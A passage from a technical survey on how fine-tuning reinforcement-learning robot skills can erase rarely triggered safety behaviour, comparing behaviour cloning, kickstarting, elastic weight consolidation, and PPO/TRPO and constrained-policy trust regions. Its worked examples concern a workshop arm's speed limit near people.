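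Kickstarting did worse than behaviour cloning on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in a side branch of the dungeon. Solving it unlocks valuable equipment but brings no immediate reward. The agent's early runs never reached the puzzle, so the kickstarting loss included no Sokoban states and the agent gradually lost the ability to solve it. Behaviour cloning kept training on Sokoban states throughout. Sokoban resembles a safety rule in that the behaviour matters in states that are rare during tuning and brings no immediate reward.

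The overall gap between kickstarting and cloning on NetHack can't be attributed solely to the states on which each loss is measured. The cloning data came from AutoAscend's games rather than the pretrained policy's, and the cloning weight stayed fixed while the kickstarting weight decayed.

The other two experiments had state coverage gaps. Montezuma's Revenge is a platform game played through a series of rooms. Wołczyk and colleagues pretrained an agent from Room 7 onwards, then tuned it on the whole game. The agent began to reach Room 7 after about 20 million steps. By then, without an anchor, its success rate in that room had dropped well below the pretrained level, and it never fully recovered. Cloning and EWC both kept the rate steady, though cloning led to a higher score in the full game. In a further test on Room 14, cloning failed to prevent the early drop.

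In the robot experiment, a simulated arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push an object around a wall, all in one episode. The pretrained policy could do only the last two stages, which it did perfectly. With behaviour cloning, the arm completed all four stages 80% of the time. Episodic replay was second best and EWC third, while fine-tuning without an anchor was no better than training from scratch. After 100,000 steps, the unanchored policy still gave high probability to some of the right actions for pushing around the wall, but its success rate at that stage was already zero.

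Kickstarting failed completely in both of these tasks. The reference had no training in hammering or pushing, so its outputs in those states did not indicate what the arm should do. The loss still trained the arm to imitate them, which interfered with learning the early stages. It also did not protect the later stages, because the arm was not reaching them.

A control experiment supports this account. When Wołczyk and colleagues put the two familiar stages first, forgetting disappeared and unanchored tuning did about as well as the anchored methods. Adding unfamiliar stages before the familiar ones made forgetting worse. The team measured how much pretraining sped up learning on the wall task, on a scale where 0 means no gain over training from scratch and 1 is the maximum. With four new stages first, cloning scored 0.97, EWC 0.62 and unanchored tuning 0.00.

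EWC did better than unanchored fine-tuning but worse than behaviour cloning in all three environments. On NetHack, the policy performed worse after tuning with EWC than before. Its advantage is that it needs no stored states during tuning.

The choice of states matters for planners too. *Hierarchically Decoupled Imitation for Morphological Transfer* (Hejna, Abbeel and Pinto, 2020) moved a planner from a simple simulated robot to a more complex one, then tuned it with a KL penalty towards the original planner. As in kickstarting, the penalty was measured in states the new planner visited, but it used reverse KL. Hejna and colleagues argue that this keeps the planner near the states where the original performed best. That works only if the new robot starts out in such states, and the penalty does not keep the low-level skills close to their pretrained versions.

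### Cloning and replay in recent robot fine-tuning

The effect of a behaviour-cloning loss depends on which data the skill is trained to imitate. Many methods for fine-tuning on new experience keep the cloning loss from pretraining but apply it to whatever data is in the current buffer. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that this still indirectly keeps the policy close to its pretrained version, because that version and its successors collected the new data.

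Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Freeze, Don't Clone*, found that the indirect anchor fails once the original data are gone. The policy then imitates its own recent actions, which cover fewer and fewer situations, and this erases the pretrained behaviour. They tested 35 simulated movement and manipulation tasks. On a two-cube task, success after a million steps was 40% if cloning continued throughout and 85% if it stopped when tuning began. On a football task for a four-legged robot, the figures were 19% and 71%. Changing the weight of the cloning loss by a factor of ten in either direction did not prevent the collapse. Filling the buffer with 25,000 steps from the pretrained policy prevented it, but stopping the cloning still worked better.

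These results do not count against imitating a fixed reference. In one method that Islam and colleagues tested, a second network learns to choose actions while a penalty keeps it close to the frozen pretrained model. Success fell to zero when they removed the penalty.

Large models may need less protection against forgetting. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, used reinforcement learning to tune vision-language-action models on one task after another with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. On one set of tasks, plain tuning reached 81.2% average success and lost only 0.3 percentage points on earlier tasks. Average success was 80.2% with replay of expert demonstrations, 73.4% with a method that also stores the network's earlier outputs and trains it to reproduce them, and 66.1% with EWC.

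Changing any part of the recipe brought forgetting back. The loss on earlier tasks rose to 78.7 points with supervised learning in place of reinforcement learning, 40.9 without LoRA and 11.4 with a much smaller network. Many hierarchies use small networks for their skills, so the case for replay is stronger for them than for large models.

### What success rates leave out

All these experiments measure scores or task success. Wołczyk and colleagues state that they care about forgetting only where it affects the new task. None of their results shows whether a tuned skill still obeys a rule that rarely applies, and a robot can complete all four stages while breaking such a rule.

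*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) measured safety costs as well as forgetting. In one test, a simulated running robot loses and regains its legs every million steps, and incurs a cost of 1 whenever it exceeds a speed limit of about 3.2 metres per second. In another, an arm must move objects without tipping over a coffee mug. Existing methods generally failed to keep costs low and prevent forgetting at the same time. An earlier study from the same project, *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025), found that Constrained Policy Optimization, which limits expected cost, forgot more than PPO with EWC. Both studies treat safety as a limit on average cost. Coursey and colleagues note that under a hard constraint, it would become essential never to forget safety-critical behaviour.

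### Rare states in the buffer

A buffer can preserve a skill's success rate without containing the states where a rule applies. In the four-stage robot task, Wołczyk and colleagues cut the cloning buffer from 10,000 samples to 100, and performance was still good after a larger initial drop. The workshop arm had a person within reach in 1 of every 10,000 pretraining states. A random sample of 100 states has a 99% chance of including none with a person within reach, and a sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance.

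Good behaviour during tuning makes the shortage worse. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) showed that an agent which learns to avoid a catastrophe stops collecting data about it. The dangerous states almost disappear from its training data, the network forgets them, and the agent starts entering them again. Agents can forget rare successes in the same way. In *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft* (2020), agents got better at the early parts of a long task and worse at the later ones, because most updates concerned the early parts.

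To train a network that predicts danger, Lipton and colleagues kept dangerous states in a separate buffer and drew half of each batch from it. A designer can sample a cloning buffer the same way.

Let q be the share of cloning samples with a person in reach. The loss is

L = (1 − q) · D_ordinary + q · D_near

where the two D terms are the average forward KL in each kind of state. Suppose tuning has shifted the "place" skill by 0.02 nats in ordinary states. With a person in reach, it now moves too fast half the time, which is a forward KL of about 0.69 nats.

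| Sampling | Share near a person, q | Cloning loss | Part due to states near a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in pretraining | 0.0001 | 0.0201 nats | 0.3% |
| Half from a separate buffer | 0.5 | 0.357 nats | 97% |

With ordinary sampling, the violations barely affect the loss, and a designer watching its value would not notice them.

Oversampling also changes the balance between reward and penalty. Suppose that moving fast earns one extra unit of reward, the cloning loss has weight β = 0.5, and people are as close as often on the new task as they were in pretraining. Suppose too that the network can adjust its behaviour near people separately from everything else. The best tuned policy then chooses a probability p of moving too fast that maximises

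p − c · KL(π₀ ‖ π),  where c = β · q / (share of the new task spent near a person)

With ordinary sampling, c is 0.5 and the best p is about one half. If half the samples are drawn from states near people, c rises to 2,500 and the best p falls to barely above one in a million, which is how often the reference skill breaks the rule.

If a new planner brings the arm within reach of people in 1 state in 100, the same cloning loss with ordinary sampling gives c = 0.005, and the arm moves too fast 99.5% of the time. Kickstarting would hold c at 0.5, because it samples from the states the skill now visits. The oversampled buffer gives c = 25, which still keeps p close to one in a million.

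Real networks do not adjust each state separately, so these figures describe an ideal case. Oversampling also doesn't add variety. If a buffer contains a single state with a person in reach, drawing it half the time teaches the skill to behave well only in that scene. Collecting 1,000 such states from ordinary operation would take about 10 million steps. A designer who has kept the reference network can instead simulate such scenes and record what the reference does in each, but must first know which states the rule depends on. Wołczyk and colleagues warn that it may be hard to identify where a policy needs preserving.

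## Elastic weight consolidation and the weights that rare states depend on

Unlike a cloning loss, elastic weight consolidation (EWC) needs no stored states during tuning. Before tuning, the designer runs the reference skill and estimates how strongly its behaviour depends on each network weight. During tuning, a penalty keeps the important weights near their old values and lets the others move. The penalty protects only the weights estimated to be important, so it may miss those that matter for a rule that applies in 1 state in 10,000.

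Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced the method so that one network could learn several tasks in sequence. Write θᵢ for weight i of the tuned skill and θ₀ᵢ for its pretrained value. Training minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)²

where L_new is the loss on the new task, λ sets the strength of the penalty and Fᵢ is the estimated importance of weight i. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring on each weight, stiffer for the weights that matter more. Large networks have many settings that perform equally well, so there is probably a solution to the new task close to the old one.

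"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" tested EWC on handwritten digits whose pixels were scrambled differently for each task. Penalizing changes to every weight equally preserved the old task fairly well but left the network too little freedom to learn the new one. With EWC, the network learned the new task and retained the old one. On ten Atari games played in turn, an agent without EWC never learned to play more than one game. With EWC it learned several, though it scored lower than ten separate networks would have.

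### From average KL to a penalty on weights

The importance Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, a measure of how much the policy's action probabilities change when the weight changes slightly. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, derive the EWC penalty from KL divergence. Let Δᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ be the change in weight i, and start with the average forward KL over pretraining states:

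D(Δ) = E[ KL( π₀(a|s) ‖ π(a|s) ) ]

This is the behaviour-cloning loss with pretraining states in the buffer. Now expand it in powers of Δ:

- The constant term is zero, because the two policies are identical when no weight has changed.
- The linear term is zero as well. KL divergence is never negative, so its value of zero at Δ = 0 is a minimum, and the slope there is flat.
- The quadratic term is ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Fᵢⱼ Δᵢ Δⱼ.

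The numbers Fᵢⱼ make up the Fisher information matrix:

Fᵢⱼ = E[ ∂ln π₀(a|s)/∂θᵢ · ∂ln π₀(a|s)/∂θⱼ ]

The average runs over pretraining states and over the reference skill's own actions in them. A network with a million weights has a trillion such entries, so EWC keeps only the diagonal ones, Fᵢ = Fᵢᵢ. That leaves

D(Δ) ≈ ½ Σᵢ Fᵢ Δᵢ²

which, multiplied by λ, is the EWC penalty. EWC is therefore a cheap substitute for cloning the reference on its pretraining states. Reverse KL has the same quadratic term, so the choice of direction makes no difference while the changes are small.

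Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, derives the same penalty by a Bayesian route and describes it as an approximation to the old task's loss that is correct only locally. He also found that when a model is tuned on several tasks in a row, adding a new penalty after each task while keeping the old ones counts the earliest data more than once. He recommends a single penalty centred on the most recent weights. However, that penalty pulls towards the last tuned skill instead of the pretrained weights, which is a drawback for a designer who wants a skill to stay near its pretrained version.

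### What the approximation leaves out

Dropping the off-diagonal terms ignores how weights act together. Suppose n weights each affect the arm's speed in the same way, so that Fᵢⱼ equals f for every pair, and tuning raises all of them by δ. The full quadratic term is ½n²fδ², while the diagonal version gives ½nfδ². With 100 such weights, EWC underestimates the change in behaviour by a factor of 100. It can also overestimate the change. If half the weights rise by δ and half fall by δ, the effects cancel and the arm behaves as before, but the penalty is still ½nfδ².

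The expansion also assumes that Δ is small, as *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) notes. Fine-tuning may run for millions of steps, and the penalty does not indicate when the weights have moved too far for the approximation to hold.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested their importance estimates by training an agent on one Atari game, adding random noise to its weights and recording the score. Noise concentrated on the weights with low Fisher information lowered the score less than equal noise on all weights, so the estimates were informative. The team then restricted the noise to changes that, according to the estimate, would not affect the network's output. The score still fell about as much as with the noise concentrated on low-importance weights. They concluded that their method was overconfident about which weights were unimportant. The test measured average score,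 so it would barely have registered damage confined to rare situations.

In a hierarchy, Fᵢ is an average over skill codes as well as states. If one network produces all the skills and pretraining rarely used "place", the weights that only "place" relies on get low importance, no matter how much care that skill requires.

### Near-certain choices carry little Fisher information

Policies that choose among a fixed set of actions usually end in a softmax, which converts the actions' scores into probabilities. When such a policy is almost certain of its choice, its Fisher information is close to zero.

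For a choice between two actions, the Fisher information about the difference z between their scores is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of them.

| Choice made by the reference skill | Probabilities | Fisher information about z |
|---|---|---|
| Approach the shelf from the left or the right | 50% and 50% | 0.25 |
| Move slowly or too fast with a person in reach | 99.9999% and 0.0001% | 0.000001 |

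No safety rule depends on the left-or-right choice, yet it gets 250,000 times as much protection per state as the choice to stay slow near a person. Because people are in reach in only 1 state in 10,000, the ratio rises to about 2.5 billion when averaged over states.

These values are accurate for small changes. Raising z by one near a person makes the fast motion 2.7 times as likely, but its probability is still under three in a million. However, EWC assumes the curve stays this flat however far z moves. For the arm to move too fast half the time, z has to rise by 13.8. The quadratic formula gives a forward KL of ½ × 0.000001 × 13.8², or about 0.0001 nats, for that change. The actual forward KL is 0.69 nats, about 7,000 times larger.

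Oversampling helps less with EWC than with cloning. If half the samples show a person in reach, a skill that breaks the rule half the time adds about 0.35 nats to the cloning loss but only about 0.00005 nats to the EWC estimate.

Estimating F from recorded actions makes the problem worse. Each slow action near a person contributes p², which is 10⁻¹², and each fast action contributes almost 1. The correct average, one in a million, comes almost entirely from the fast actions. A sample will probably contain no fast actions, in which case the estimate is a million times too small.

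A designer can avoid this last error by averaging over all possible actions in each state. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compared this exact calculation with the usual shortcuts on an image task, and noted that papers rarely report which one they use. EWC reached 84.9% accuracy with the exact calculation, 83.8% with one label per image sampled from the network's predictions, and 83.3% with the true labels. Without EWC, accuracy was 69.5%. The standard errors were about 0.7 points, so the ordering of the shortcuts is uncertain.

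Van de Ven's results also show why a λ from one paper may not suit another. On a simpler digit task, one common shortcut needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact method. When computing power is limited, he advises using fewer samples and keeping the calculation exact. Accuracy with 500 images was 84.6%, almost the same as with all of them. His advice is sensible for average accuracy, but a sample of 500 is very unlikely to contain a state that occurs once in 10,000 steps.

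Chaudhry and colleagues observed that the gradients used to compute the Fisher information, F, are close to zero once training has converged, which can make the penalty negligible. They therefore averaged F over training and added a second importance score based on how much each weight had helped to reduce the loss.

Liu and Chang (2026) give the fullest analysis in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*. They show that, in the last layer of a classifier, a weight's importance is proportional to (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability of a class and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. A confident, correct prediction therefore makes importance tiny for every class. They propose reversing the sign of all the class scores (logits) while computing importance, so that the network appears confidently wrong and importance becomes large.

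This raised final accuracy from 5.8% to 58.9% on 100 image classes, with 50 learned first and the rest in ten groups of five. In a sequence of four tasks combining images and text, it raised final accuracy on the second task from 52.1% to 66.5% without making the network worse at learning new tasks. Part of the gain on images may reflect a weak baseline, because Liu and Chang built those experiments on PyCIL, a library that van de Ven lists among those using the crudest estimate of F.

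Applied to the workshop arm, the reversal would raise the importance of a slow action near a person from 10⁻¹² to almost 1 and leave the left-or-right choice at 0.25. The slow action would then rank higher, as a safety engineer would want. But the result no longer approximates a KL divergence, so λ can't be read as a penalty per nat. Liu and Chang also tested the reversal only on classifiers, and it doesn't protect behaviour in states missing from the sample.

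Many robot skills output continuous motor commands from a Gaussian distribution. The Fisher information about the mean action is then 1/σ², so a more certain skill gets more protection, the opposite of the softmax case. *First-order and second-order variants of the gradient descent in a unified framework* (2018) makes the equivalent point that, under a fixed limit on KL divergence, the permitted weight changes shrink as the variance falls. The quadratic formula is also exact for shifts in the mean action, though not for changes in the weights that produce them. The softmax problem therefore applies mainly to planners that pick from a list of skills and to skills that pick from a list of actions.

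### Rare states in the importance sample

The sample of steps used to estimate weight importance can miss rare states, just as a cloning buffer can. With 1,000 pretraining steps chosen at random, the chance that none has a person in reach is about 90%. Kirkpatrick and colleagues drew 100 batches of 32 steps each time they estimated importance for an Atari game, and a sample of that size (3,200 steps) would miss the workshop's rare states 73% of the time. Reducing this risk to 5% takes about 30,000 steps.

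These figures treat steps as independent, which is optimistic if the sample is one continuous run, because people arrive and stay for a while. If someone is within reach for 100 steps at a time, about once every million steps, a run of 1,000 consecutive steps has a 99.9% chance of including no visits.

If a state is missing from the sample, EWC can leave some weights unprotected. For example, a unit in the network might switch on only when a person is within reach, and slow the arm down. In a sample without people, the unit is always off, so small changes to its weights don't affect any action. Their Fisher information is then exactly zero, and EWC doesn't penalise changes to them.

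These weights will not necessarily change. If nobody comes near the arm during the new task, the task's gradient for them is also zero, and they keep their old values. But if the planner brings the arm close to people and the reward favours speed, tuning can disable the unit without any penalty. The unit can also stop working even if its own weights stay the same, because it takes its input from earlier layers that are used in every state. EWC protects those layers only as far as ordinary behaviour depends on them.

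A minimum penalty on changing each weight would help. Huszár's derivation includes one, a constant added to each Fᵢ that represents the prior distribution over weights, but standard EWC sets it to zero. Too large a constant could interfere with learning, since equal penalties on all weights in the scrambled-digit experiment kept the network from learning the new task properly.

EWC has one advantage over a cloning buffer, because keeping a weight fixed preserves its effect in every state, including states that nobody recorded. With a large enough λ and a minimum stiffness, the skill barely changes anywhere, but this is nearly the same as freezing it.

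### EWC on robots with safety limits

*On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* and its larger successor by Coursey and colleagues both tested EWC on simulated robots that lose and regain their legs. The robots were the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. They earned more reward for running faster but had a speed limit, and each run had eight stages.

Both studies used PPO with an EWC penalty as their basic method. After each stage, the researchers used recent experience to estimate how important each of the policy's weights was, then added a new penalty to the earlier ones. The first study used the last 20 episodes for this estimate, and the second used only the last one. Episodes in the second study's robot-arm tasks last 500 steps, so at least 95% of them would miss a state that occurs on average once every 10,000 steps.

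Coursey and colleagues also tried two variants:

- **Cost-Fisher EWC** divides each step's contribution to the Fisher information by one plus its cost, so that weights linked to unsafe behaviour get less protection.
- **Safe EWC** leaves the importance estimate alone and subtracts five times the cost from the reward.

The table gives their HalfCheetah results, averaged over three conditions (intact, no front leg, no back leg) and five random seeds. Total cost is the cost recorded during training for each visit to a condition, with its standard deviation. Forgetting is the drop in reward when a condition returns, as a share of the range of rewards. Constrained Policy Optimization is there for comparison.

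| Method | Final reward | Forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 ± 2,759 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 ± 3,476 |
| PPO with Cost-Fisher EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 ± 3,417 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 ± 110 |
| PPO with Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 ± 452 |

Plain EWC reduced the cost by 13%, much less than the variation between runs. On Ant, costs rose from 9,181 to 11,062. Consolidation had no consistent effect on safety, and there was little reason to expect one, because the objectives of PPO and PPO with EWC do not include the speed limit. Neither agent learned to respect it. In the first study, the agent with plain EWC had a cost of 25,044 on the undamaged HalfCheetah, against 787 for Constrained Policy Optimization. It also earned more than twice the reward, because it ran as fast as it could. EWC had no safe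 behaviour to preserve, so these results cannot show whether it would keep a rule that a skill had already learned.

Cost-Fisher EWC was no better on cost. Its formula can only reduce the importance of weights. On the running tasks it can reduce importance by at most half, because a step's cost is at most 1. If a reference skill broke no rules during the importance sample, every cost is zero and the method is identical to plain EWC. It would therefore have added nothing for the workshop arm, whose reference skill is almost always slow near people.

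The big reduction came from putting the cost into the reward. It is unclear how much EWC contributed, because Coursey and colleagues did not test PPO with the same altered reward but without EWC. When they instead added the cost to the training loss, the reward, forgetting and cost matched those of plain EWC to the last reported digit. They suggest that the cost term was too weak relative to the others. A simpler explanation is that a recorded cost does not depend on the network's current weights, so adding it to the loss leaves the gradient unchanged.

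Safe EWC's advantage over Constrained Policy Optimization also needs careful interpretation. On HalfCheetah the two ranges overlap. On Ant the difference is clear, at 312 against 886, but Constrained Policy Optimization was allowed a cost of up to 25, while Safe EWC's reward penalised every violation.

### The arm and the coffee mug

The robot-arm tasks showed how much the altered reward could reduce performance. The arm had to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then repeat all three, with a coffee mug between the arm and each goal. The cost function was the mug's tilt in degrees.

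| Method | Success rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with EWC | 0.88 | 130,253 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 0.85 | 68,818 |
| PPO with Safe EWC | 0.14 | 25,014 |

Safe EWC had by far the lowest cost of the three, but the arm usually failed, succeeding 39% of the time with the button, 3% with the tap and never with the drawer. Some of the apparent safety is probably inactivity, because an arm that stays away from its goal is unlikely to knock over a mug in front of it. The size of the penalty may explain the inactivity. Coursey and colleagues kept the multiplier of five from the running tasks, where a violation took 5 points off the reward. A mug lying on its side has a cost of 90, so it takes off 450 points at every step.

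Changing the task led to more violations. When the arm switched from the tap to the button, the cost under Constrained Policy Optimization rose sharply, although the rule about the mug had not changed. It rose again when the arm returned to the button task. Coursey and colleagues interpret this as the agent forgetting its safety constraint. The cost could also have risen because the new task sends the arm through different positions, where the old behaviour may never have been safe. The cost curves do not distinguish between these two explanations.

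Safe EWC avoided these spikes on the arm, but it had so little success at the tasks that the comparison is hardly fair. On the running robots, costs rose at the start of a new stage under every method Coursey and colleagues plotted, including Safe EWC. Both studies limit only average cost, so a brief spike is acceptable if later costs are low. In the workshop, a planner that starts calling "place" in a new setting could cause the same kind of spike, but there the first violation would break the rule.

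Testing whether EWC preserves a learned rule would require training a skill with a reward that penalizes violations, then tuning it on a new task without that penalty and with EWC as the only protection. Neither study did this. In both, the agents that learned the speed limit were penalized for violations throughout training.

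## Trust regions and drift over many updates

The robot experiments with EWC used PPO and Constrained Policy Optimization. Both build on trust regions, which limit the size of each update but not the total distance from the pretrained skill, so small steps can add up to a large change.

### From the largest divergence to the average

After an update the policy meets different states, and the algorithm has no data from them yet. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, estimated the new policy's return from the states the old policy had visited, and proved a limit on the error:

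J(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − C · maxₛ KL( π_old(a|s) ‖ π_new(a|s) ),  where C = 4γε/(1 − γ)²

Here L is the estimate and ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. The maximum is over all states, so a change in one rare state is penalised as much as the same change in every state. If each update maximises the right-hand side exactly, the return never falls.

TRPO departs from this theorem in two ways. First, it replaces the penalty with a limit δ on the divergence, because with a discount of 0.99 the penalty coefficient C is 39,600 times ε, which would make every step tiny. The limit was 0.01 nats in the locomotion experiments. Second, it limits the average divergence over the states the old policy visited, because limiting it in every state would require far too many constraints to solve. Schulman and colleagues call this average a heuristic approximation.

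"Trust Region Policy Optimization" could test a limit on the maximum KL divergence only on cart-pole, a small problem in which a six-parameter policy balances a pole on a cart. This version learned somewhat more slowly than TRPO, which limits the average KL divergence, and the paper concluded that the two limits have a similar effect. But the test compared total reward, so it is weak evidence about what happens to a skill in states it rarely visits.

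Replacing the maximum KL divergence with the average is still standard. *JKO-GRPO* (2026), which fine-tunes vision-language-action models, restates TRPO with the maximum in the theorem and the average in the constraint. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) also averages over the batch, "for tractability".

Even the full theorem guarantees only that expected return will not fall. If moving fast near a person earns more reward, an update that makes the policy break the workshop rule this way counts as an improvement.

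### What PPO's clipping limits

TRPO needs second-order calculations to solve its constrained problem. PPO avoids them by changing the objective so that ordinary gradient methods can handle it. Take an action from the latest batch, with estimated advantage A, and let r be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, maximise the batch average of

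min( r·A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2)·A )

where clip replaces any value outside the range with the nearest end of it. If the action turned out better than expected, raising its probability improves the objective until r reaches 1.2, after which the objective is flat. If it turned out worse, the objective goes flat at 0.8.

Clipping thus removes the incentive to move the policy further but does not pull it back. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that clipping is neither a hard trust region nor a safety guarantee, because it limits the incentive without bounding the ratio or the KL divergence.

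In practice, PPO's probability ratio does leave the clipping range. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) recorded ratios above 4 on almost all their tasks. One network produces the probabilities of all actions, so gradients from other samples can keep pushing a sample's ratio outwards after clipping has removed that sample's own gradient. The condition for this held in 25% to 45% of a million samples, depending on the task.

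They also proved that the KL divergence can be arbitrarily large even if every measured ratio stays in range, because the ratio covers only the action the policy took. Suppose a batch includes one state with a person in reach, where the workshop arm moves too fast one time in a million and otherwise moves slowly. In this batch it moved slowly. If noise makes the estimated advantage negative, the objective improves as the slow motion becomes less likely, until r reaches 0.8. By then the arm moves too fast in that state one time in five. The probability of the fast motion has risen 200,000-fold, while the measured ratio has stayed in range. A single update would rarely go so far, but clipping would not prevent it.

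Wang and colleagues still found that clipping does much to restrain the policy and keep training stable. They propose penalising the KL divergence once it passes a limit, to pull the policy back. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) cites a result more favourable to clipping, which is that with a suitable gradient step size it can act as a trust region in total variation, the largest difference in the probability that two policies give to any set of actions. Trivedi, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust Regions Sell, But Who's Buying?* that a limit on average KL does not directly prevent rare, large jumps in the ratio.

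PPO also has a version with a KL penalty, which measures divergence from the policy just before each update. After the first round, it therefore doesn't anchor the policy to the pretrained one. This version doubles the penalty's weight when an update moves the policy more than 1.5 times the target divergence, and halves the weight when the divergence is below the target divided by 1.5. In tests on seven simulated robot tasks, the best such penalty scored 0.74 and clipping scored 0.82, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result on each task.

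### How small updates add up

After each round, PPO uses the updated policy as the "old" policy for the next round. TRPO and Constrained Policy Optimization also measure each step from the latest policy. A tighter limit slows drift but does not pull the policy back toward its starting point. In the update rule that Niu and colleagues derive for vision-language-action models, a smaller trust region gives more weight to the policy from the previous round.

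For a single Gaussian action coordinate with a fixed standard deviation, the drift is easy to calculate. Since the KL divergence is half the squared shift in the mean, measured in standard deviations, a limit of δ nats allows a shift of √(2δ), which is 0.141 standard deviations for δ = 0.01. If n updates all move the mean in the same direction, the total shift is n√(2δ), and the divergence from the starting point is

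½ · ( n√(2δ) )² = n²δ

After 30 updates of 0.01 nats each, the policy's mean has moved 4.24 standard deviations and the policy is 9 nats from its pretrained version. The 30 divergences in the training log add up to only 0.3 nats, so summing them would underestimate the change by a factor of 30.

Suppose the workshop arm's speed when a person is in reach is Gaussian, with a mean 4.75 standard deviations below the speed limit. The reference skill then has its one-in-a-million chance of moving too fast. Suppose also that the new task rewards speed, so every update raises the mean by the full amount the trust region allows.

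| Updates | Shift in mean (standard deviations) | KL from the reference skill (nats) | Chance of moving too fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 in a million |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 2 in a million |
| 10 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.04% |
| 20 | 2.83 | 4 | 2.7% |
| 30 | 4.24 | 9 | 30% |

In practice, updates rarely all move the mean in the same direction, as the table assumes. If each one moved it up or down at random, the divergence after 30 updates would average nδ, or 0.3 nats. A reward that consistently favours speed would produce drift closer to the table's. The table also assumes a stricter limit than TRPO's, because it applies the limit to this particular state, whereas TRPO limits the average across states and would allow a larger shift in this one.

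If the same 0.01-nat limit applied to the distance from a fixed reference skill, the mean could never move more than 0.141 standard deviations. The chance of moving too fast would stay at or below two in a million, whether after 30 updates or 30,000, but the skill could learn very little. A looser limit of 0.5 nats would allow a shift of one standard deviation and raise the maximum chance to about 87 in a million.

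A KL penalty towards the reference also stops the drift, at a point that depends on the reward. Suppose each standard deviation of extra speed adds g units of reward and the penalty has weight β. Training then maximises g·m − β·m²/2, where m is the shift in the mean, and the skill settles at m = g/β. With only a trust region, the mean keeps moving for as long as extra speed increases the reward. Methods that rely on clipping alone, such as Zou and colleagues' planner training, therefore have no limit on total change apart from the length of training. A designer can use a trust region to keep each update stable and a KL penalty to limit the total change.

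### The bound in Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, added a safety cost to the trust region method. Each update maximises estimated reward under two limits: the estimated expected cost must be at most d, and the average KL divergence from the current policy must be at most δ. The cost estimate uses states that the current policy visited, so the new policy's true cost can exceed the budget. They proved a bound on the excess:

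expected cost of new policy ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1 − γ)²

To find ε_C, take the cost advantage of the new policy's actions in each state, meaning how much their expected cost differs from the current policy's, and pick the largest value in any state. The bound follows from three inequalities:

- An average KL divergence of at most δ means an average total variation of at most √(δ/2).
- An early change of action can affect every later state. An average total variation of D can therefore change the visitation distribution by up to 2γD/(1 − γ), adding up the changes over all states.
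- Each unit of that change alters the cost per step by at most ε_C, and the discounted steps add up to 1/(1 − γ).

Multiplying the three gives the second term of the bound, the slack.

At the ordinary settings of δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the slack is about 1,400 times ε_C. In the workshop each violation costs 1, so the discounted total can never exceed 100. If an update makes the arm move too fast half the time in a single state near a person, ε_C is about 0.5 and the slack is 700, seven times the highest possible total. Reducing the slack to 1 would require a step limit of about 0.00000002 nats. Achiam and colleagues ran their experiments with budgets between 0.1 and 10 and a discount of 0.995, which raises the multiplier to about 5,600.

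The algorithm does much better than its bound. The simulated robots stayed close to the budget on average in every environment tested. The algorithm re-estimates the cost at each update, shrinks any step whose sampled estimates break a limit, and switches to reducing cost alone if no acceptable step exists. In most of the tasks, the cost also included a predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon, which made up for most of the remaining error. Because the budget is a fixed number, excess cost does not build up over updates the way a skill's drift does.

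This is good evidence that the method controls average cost in the settings tested, though its costs rose sharply in the changing environments that Coursey and colleagues used. Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute poor constraint satisfaction to the approximations that make each update solvable. They first calculate the best action distribution under limits on expected cost and average KL, then train the network to match it. Both limits still apply to averages, and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) also describes the trust region as a limit on expected KL.

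A bound of the same form can apply to the probability of a catastrophe. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trains a network to overestimate the chance of failure, and the robot redraws any action that the network rates as too risky. This cut failures during training by up to half compared with earlier methods. But the paper's upper limit on the probability of failure after an update includes the same slack term. At δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that term alone exceeds 1 once ε_C is above 0.0007, which makes the limit uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The paper also acknowledges that an agent that learns about failure only from a failure signal must fail a few times in training.

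### Limits in each state

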